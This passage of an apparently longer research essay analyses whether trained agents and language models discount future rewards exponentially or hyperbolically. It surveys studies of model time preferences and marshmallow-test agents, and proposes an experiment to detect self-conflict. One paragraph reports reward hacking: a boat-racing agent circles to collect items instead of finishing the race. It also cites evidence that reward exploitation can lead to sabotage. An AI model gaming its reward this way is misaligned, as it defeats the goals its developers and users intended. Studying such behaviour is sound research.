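Ayoub and colleagues are an exception because they used a lower γ, though their aim was to shorten the model's reasoning rather than to give it a particular attitude to time. One model's responses to a set of school mathematics problems became 22% shorter, with almost no change in accuracy. The discount factor has to stay close to 1 to preserve accuracy. Even with γ = 0.999, a 90% chance of success after 100 tokens is worth more than certain success after 300. Ayoub and colleagues therefore lowered γ only as far as they could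 without losing accuracy in training.

Other developers keep γ at 1 and subtract some reward from long responses. Lattimore and Hutter mention the general form of this approach, in which the agent has no discount function and any preference for early results is built into the rewards.

With γ = 1, every reward before the end of the episode has full weight, and that weight never changes. This is the same as having a fixed lifetime, so premise 2 still applies. If 10 units and 15 units are both available before the end, the objective ranks the 15 higher however far off they are. If the only reward comes at the end, the model never has to choose between an early reward and a late one.

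The best action may still change as the end approaches. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that in a task with a deadline, the value of a state can depend on the time because fewer decisions remain. A model should check a doubtful answer if it has thousands of tokens left, but give it unchecked if it has only 20. It could have planned both responses from the beginning, so the change is not a preference reversal. In a similar example with discounting from Tannira and Bettencourt, a reward grows by the same amount each day and the agent discounts at 5% a day. The agent collects the reward on day 20, as it had planned on every earlier day.

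The objective gives no weight to rewards after an episode ends. Suppose a model talks to the same user on Sunday and on Thursday, and each conversation is a separate episode. On Sunday, an agent that followed the objective would give up 15 units of reward on Thursday for the smallest gain on Sunday, but on Thursday it would give those 15 units full weight. If one agent takes part in both conversations, the weights it gives to rewards are inconsistent, for the same reason as those of the agent with the two-step window.

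This is neglect more than conflict. If offered a choice on Sunday between 10 and 15 units on Thursday, the agent is indifferent, so its later preference for the 15 does not contradict an earlier preference for the 10. It is also unclear whether the two conversations involve one agent, since the same network produces both but may have no memory of the first during the second. Training on episodes that span several conversations would extend the objective across the gap between them.

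### A policy need not contain its objective

The objective is part of the training process. Training produces a network that turns situations into actions, and this network may not calculate discounted reward anywhere. Premise 4 therefore does not follow, even if the network's policy is optimal for its training tasks.

Suppose training always offers the 10 units immediately and the 15 one step later, with γ = 0.8. The agent learns to wait. But training doesn't determine what it will do if both rewards are delayed by another four steps, because networks that get a perfect score in training can differ on that choice. One network might have learned to compare discounted rewards, and it would still wait for the 15. Another might have learned to refuse any immediate reward and otherwise take whichever comes first. It would choose the 10 units in advance and then refuse them once they were available.

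Pursuing a badly chosen reward is a separate problem. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes a boat-racing program that was supposed to win races but also received rewards for collecting items. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. The program maximised its training reward, so its behaviour is consistent with premise 4, which fails only if the agent pursues something other than that reward. The survey also cites evidence that models which learn to exploit flawed rewards may go on to more serious misbehaviour, such as sabotage, so training can create tendencies that nobody deliberately rewarded.

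An agent may also express reversals because its training rewarded them. Suppose a program earns 1 unit each time it correctly predicts the choices of a person who prefers $15 to an earlier $10 when both are far off, but takes the $10 once it is immediately available. Whatever its γ, the program does best by predicting the reversal. It ranks its own rewards consistently, but its answers would look like a reversal to anyone who took them as its preferences about money. The same could happen with language models, which first learn to predict human writing and then often receive rewards for responses that people like. Their γ therefore does not determine how they will choose between dated payments.

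### What the argument does establish

A defender of the argument can reply that few of these failures are self-conflict in the strong form, which requires the agent to predict its later choice and act to prevent it. The four-step planner does not predict its change of plan, and a network with inaccurate value estimates does not detect the errors.

An agent that restricts its own later choices may still have consistent preferences. Many learning programs occasionally act at random to explore. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.8 has a 5% chance of taking Thursday's 10 units by accident. On Sunday, it values Friday's 15 units 0.82 units more than Thursday's 10, so it would give up to 0.04 units to have the 10-unit option withdrawn. On Thursday it will still prefer the 15 units, so the restriction protects it from a mistake rather than a change of preference. To show strong self-conflict, an experimenter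 would have to show both that the agent gives up reward to restrict its choices and that its ranking changes.

Even with this defence, some trained agents can be in conflict with themselves. The planner with a complete map reverses its preference without new information, and a trader could take up to 9.1 units from it in two exchanges. A program that uses a fixed mixture of discount factors has the same weakness, however accurately it learns each value.

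The argument proves only that if an agent applies one γ to all rewards, estimates them accurately and chooses by their discounted value, it cannot reverse its preference between two dated rewards without new information. If an agent trained with one fixed γ does reverse its preference in this way, the cause must be how the agent plans, what it has learned, or how its designers have combined or divided up its rewards, rather than the exponential discounting in its objective.

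## How language models choose between sooner and later rewards

A language model first learns to predict text that people have written, much of it about temptation, procrastination and regret. Developers then usually train it further with a discount factor of γ = 1, and those who use a lower γ generally discount exponentially. Neither training objective includes hyperbolic discounting. If a model chooses as a hyperbolic discounter would, the pattern probably comes from the human text or from how the model arrives at its answers.

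### Choices between dated sums of money

In 2023 and 2024, researchers reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people. Those models are now several generations old, and later results look quite different.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a sum of $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as the immediate $1,000. If that sum were $2,000 at 24 months, a hyperbola through that point would predict an equivalent sum of $3,500 at 60 months, while an exponential curve would predict about $5,660. Estimates at several delays can therefore distinguish the two curves.

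GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic discount curve closely and an exponential one poorly. Among the other models, larger ones fitted the hyperbola better. The researchers excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so this trend describes only the models that remained. They also concluded that the larger models "place considerable weight on future value", but the shape of the curve does not establish that, because a hyperbolic discounter can still discount steeply. With k = 1 per month, it values a reward 60 months away at less than 2% of its full value.

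In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose, on behalf of a user, between $100 immediately and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers repeated every question 20 times, reversed the order of the options in half of the repetitions, and calculated the yearly interest rate that best matched each model's choices. The table gives the rates for six of the models and a consistency score for each, which would be 1 if every answer matched the rate.

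| Model | Implied yearly rate | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 |

GPT-5 mini had the lowest rate, 3.8%. Newer models were generally more consistent. When the prompt gave an interest rate to follow, the 15 models tested this way chose accordingly 94% to 100% of the time, so difficulty with compound interest probably explains little of their behaviour. Giving the user one of 36 names made almost no difference to the rates in the six models checked.

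The models' discount rates are similar to those of the Danish adults whom Harrison and colleagues studied. But a model that chooses for a user may be giving what it treats as sound financial advice, which need not involve impatience. A single rate for each model also does not show whether the rate falls as the delay grows, so the scores neither confirm nor refute the hyperbolic discounting that Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

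In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a 27-question survey that psychologists use with people. People have a discount rate (k) of about 0.013 per day on this survey. The models scored below 0.005, so their discounting was three to eight times less steep. The models' preferences were unstable across contexts. Reasoning in writing before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

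An agent with a low score on this survey is still not very patient. With k = 0.004 per day, a payment one year away keeps 41% of its value, so the agent would need $246 in a year to give up $100 now. The models that Fish and colleagues tested would have accepted between $104 and $112. The two studies used different models, delays and wording, so both results may be right, but a discount rate measured in one test is a poor guide to choices in another.

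Not every model discounts in the usual way. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) measured how a model's willingness to wait depended on the length of the wait and the extra money offered. Qwen3-4B required less extra money for a longer wait. The larger Qwen3-8B required more, as discounting predicts, but it discounted only weakly over short delays.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a more basic failure when they gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Some questions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. On these questions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model they studied most closely, chose the ten-year payment about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose the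 payment that met the deadline in at least 95% of cases. The smaller Claude models seemed to use a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

### What the answers leave open

GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve implies it should reverse some preferences. Suppose a model discounts hyperbolically and values $2,000 in 24 months as much as $1,000 now. It will choose $1,000 now over $1,400 in a year, but it will prefer the $1,400 if both payments are delayed by four years. Mazeika and colleagues always offered the $1,000 immediately, so they did not observe this second preference. They also did not ask the model to choose again as the dates approached.

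In one respect, static tests reveal more about a language model than about a person. A person's tastes may change before the payment dates, but a model that isn't retrained gives the same range of answers to the same prompt on any date, so time invariance holds almost automatically. By Halevy's theorem, if such a model's preferences are not stationary, they must be time inconsistent.

This applies only if the model later receives the question as the same bare text. An agent in the middle of a task also has a context, the record of the conversation so far, which may include its earlier plan. That record might make the agent more or less likely to keep to the plan. A questionnaire that begins with an empty context cannot test for either effect, so a hyperbolic curve measured on one occasion does not establish that a working agent abandons its plans.

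The money is also hypothetical, so the model receives nothing when it picks the $1,400. The rewards in its training were typically scores for its answers. Its choices may simply reproduce what a person or a prudent adviser would choose.

Some models' explanations of their choices suggest that they repeat what people have written about human preferences. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) asked models to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and a shrinking amount in one week. In one answer, the model explained its switch to the later payment by what "humans tend to" value. In another, the model switched when the earlier amount fell from 17 cents to 16, and cited hyperbolic discounting. But an exponential discounter with γ = 0.94 per week would switch at the same point, so the explanation uses a term from the research literature that the choices do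 not support.

In the US Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) also found that models referred to economic research in their written reasoning. They warn that a model may recognise a standard problem and act "more like an economics student than a simulated agent". When they disguised a well-known money-sharing game as a currency trade, models generally kept more for themselves, although the mathematics was the same.

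### Patience in a series of decisions

Cook and colleagues also measured patience indirectly. They told models to act as an unemployed person who receives a benefit and gets one job offer each period. The person can accept the offer and earn that wage permanently, or keep the benefit and wait for another offer. The whole process also has a fixed chance of ending in each period, which should make waiting less attractive.

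The lowest wage an agent accepts reveals its discount factor, γ. Suppose the unemployment benefit is 5 units per period, every wage offer is equally likely to be 10 or 20 units per period, and the process never ends. Accepting an offer of 10 is worth 10/(1−γ). Holding out for 20 is worth more if γ is above 0.5, so an agent that accepts the 10 must have a γ of 0.5 or less.

The study covered open-weight models, mostly with 7 to 27 billion parameters, including Mistral Small 3.2, Phi 4 and Gemma 3. Cook and colleagues expected the models to be impatient because developers train them to give satisfying answers quickly. The researchers could infer discount factors from the models' decisions, and they report stable patterns under tightly controlled prompts. But they found that the choices fit a consistent preference less well than those in the sharing games, and that the preferences were more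 fragile. Their method assumes exponential discounting, so it can measure how patient a model is but cannot detect a hyperbolic curve.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on 15 standard preference tests with their play in three games about shared resources. They instructed the models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities. The test answers did not consistently predict play, but behaviour in one game helped predict behaviour in the others. The preferences concerned the model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, so the results are only indirect evidence about patience.

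Their method separates two possible causes of short-sighted play. One parameter is an ordinary discount factor, which lowers the weight of all later results. Another is the chance that the agent considers only the immediate result of its next action, even if it normally plans to the end. A researcher who estimated only a discount factor could mistake these occasional lapses in planning for impatience.

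### Waiting for a second marshmallow

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which preschool children could have one treat immediately or two if they waited. They told each agent that it had one marshmallow and would get two if it waited 20 minutes. At every step, a message showed how many minutes had passed, and the agent had to answer either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, while waiting until the end earned 2.

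The eight models were Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek 3.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. They came out between March 2024 and August 2025, so the results may not apply to the models of late 2026. Some agents could see what other agents did. Some received a persona, such as a child, an adult or an older person, and instructions about how much they craved sweets. Some had to ask themselves questions before they answered.

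The researchers collected 84,540 runs. On average across the conditions, 82.4% of agents waited until the end. About 6.2% ate the marshmallow in the first minute. After that, an average of about 0.7% of the remaining agents ate it at each step.

At any given step, agents playing a child had 8.65 times the odds of eating that agents playing an adult had, and agents playing an older person had 5.6 times the adult odds. Agents given no instruction about sweets had about a quarter of the odds of those told to crave them. Requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds of eating by about 10%.

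Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran the same kind of test 19,200 times using only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. 75.9% of agents waited until the end and 12.5% ate immediately. When they removed both the age persona and the instruction about sweets, nearly all agents waited. Bogdanov and colleagues found the same when they pooled all eight models.

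Agents wrote down their reasoning before they ate. Bogdanov and colleagues had another model sort these explanations into categories, and checked a sample by hand. Overall, agents cited impulse or craving in 37.4% of explanations, weighed costs and benefits in 34.4%, and cited fatigue in 10.6%. Craving was most common at the start, at 42.6%, but fell to 16% in the last six steps, when agents weighed costs and benefits in 42.4% of explanations and mentioned fatigue in 19.7%. The explanations also matched the personas. Agents playing children cited impulse in more than half of their explanations, while agents playing older people weighed costs and benefits in almost two-thirds of theirs.

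### Discounting, drift or a familiar story

A fixed discount function can explain why an agent eats one marshmallow immediately, but not why it waits for a while and then eats it. The single marshmallow is available at every step, so it is always worth 1. A hyperbolic agent values two marshmallows 20 steps away at 2/(1 + 20k), so it waits at the start if k is below 0.05. With k = 0.04, the two marshmallows are worth 1.11 at the start and 1.43 halfway through. Because the larger reward gets closer and the value of the smaller one doesn't change, an agent that waits at the first step has at least as much reason to wait at every later step. This is also true of exponential discounting.

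In one run, GPT-4o mini played an adult who was neutral about sweets. It waited for 17 minutes, then ate the marshmallow with three minutes left. A hyperbolic discounter would do this only if its discount rate k were above 1/3 per minute. But at that rate, it would have valued the two marshmallows at no more than 0.26 of a marshmallow at the start, and would have eaten the single one immediately.

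The task also hides the preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting does predict, because the smaller reward is available from the start. Suppose an agent with k = 0.08 learns about the task ten steps before it starts. It values the single marshmallow at 0.56 and the pair at 0.59, so it plans to wait. When the task starts, it values the single marshmallow at 1 and the pair at 0.77, so it eats the single one. An experimenter would see only that it ate immediately, as an impatient exponential discounter would.

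Lapses in planning of the kind that Abels and colleagues describe could explain the late failures. An agent that looks only one step ahead gets a marshmallow if it eats and nothing if it waits. If agents looked only one step ahead in 1% of decisions, about 18% of them would give in before the end, which is close to the observed share. Random errors at the same rate would have the same effect. Neither explanation accounts for the high failure rate in the first minute or the effects of the personas.

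Agents might also drift, losing track of their original aim as the context grows. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small gave in more often during the last few minutes. But a longer context alone doesn't explain this, because almost every agent without an age persona or an instruction about sweets waited through the same 20 steps. Drift might still matter when a persona makes an agent more likely to eat, or in tasks with far longer contexts.

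Imitation explains the evidence best. The models have probably encountered many accounts of the marshmallow test, and an agent playing a child who craves sweets may treat giving in as part of the role. The instruction to crave sweets may also change the agent's goal, in which case eating is not a failure of self-control. Bogdanov and colleagues think the shift from craving to fatigue most likely comes from how people write about self-control, since the models have no energy to run out of. They add that the task itself may prompt these explanations, because there is little waiting to complain about at the start. They also caution that written reasoning may not reveal what caused a choice.

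A pattern a model learned from human stories could still amount to self-conflict if it changes how the agent ranks the same dated rewards. The marshmallow experiments do not show whether it does, because the agents were not asked to rank the options in advance or given a way to put the single marshmallow out of reach.

### A direct test of self-conflict

A better experiment would include a period when both rewards are still distant. Suppose an agent earns points by completing a long series of small tasks. It can also have one of two bonuses, either 10 points at a certain step or 15 points one step later. The experiment could proceed as follows:

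1. Four steps before the smaller bonus is due, ask the agent which bonus it prefers and which one it expects to take.
2. In some runs, offer at that point to withdraw the smaller bonus for a fee of 0.2 points.
3. In the other runs, let the agent choose when the smaller bonus becomes available.
4. Give the same final choice to a fresh copy of the model that has not seen the earlier steps.

The table shows what different agents would do. The fourth agent discounts like the first, but the growing context distracts it from its plan.

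| Agent | Preference in advance | Forecast | Final choice | Pays the fee | Fresh copy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.8 | 15 | 15 | 15 | No | 15 |
| Naive hyperbolic, k = 1 | 15 | 15 | 10 | No | 10 |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic, k = 1 | 15 | 10 | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Patient, but drifts | 15 | 15 | 10 | No | 15 |

A fee of 0.2 points is less than the 0.5 points the sophisticated hyperbolic agent would pay, but more than the exponential agent would pay to guard against an occasional mistake. Researchers would have to estimate the model's discount curve before choosing the bonuses and the fee.

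Some runs should leave out the questions about preferences and forecasts, because a model may stick to a plan merely because the plan is in its context. The researchers should also repeat each choice many times and vary the order of the options, since Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 often chose an option by its position. From the start, the agent should receive the other bonuses exactly as promised, so that its trust in the two main ones does not change.

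The researchers could check for imitation by running the test in neutral language and again as a story about temptation. A reversal that appeared only in the story would suggest that the model was imitating a tempted character. They could also check whether difficult arithmetic produces the same pattern by using the shrinking immediate payments from Enke and colleagues.

The points would have to matter to the model in a way that hypothetical dollars do not. Otherwise, the experiment would measure only how well the model follows an instruction to collect points. One way to make them matter is to train the model in the same environment, with the points as its reward, but without showing it the pair of bonuses used in the test.

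Researchers could check that the test can detect a reversal by using a method from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, who made Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 more or less likely to favour long-term options by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. In the strongest case, the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one rose by a factor of about 3.4. Researchers could leave the model unaltered while it planned, then push it towards short-term options when it chose. If the test missed this deliberate reversal, failing to find one in an unaltered model would be little evidence that none occurred.
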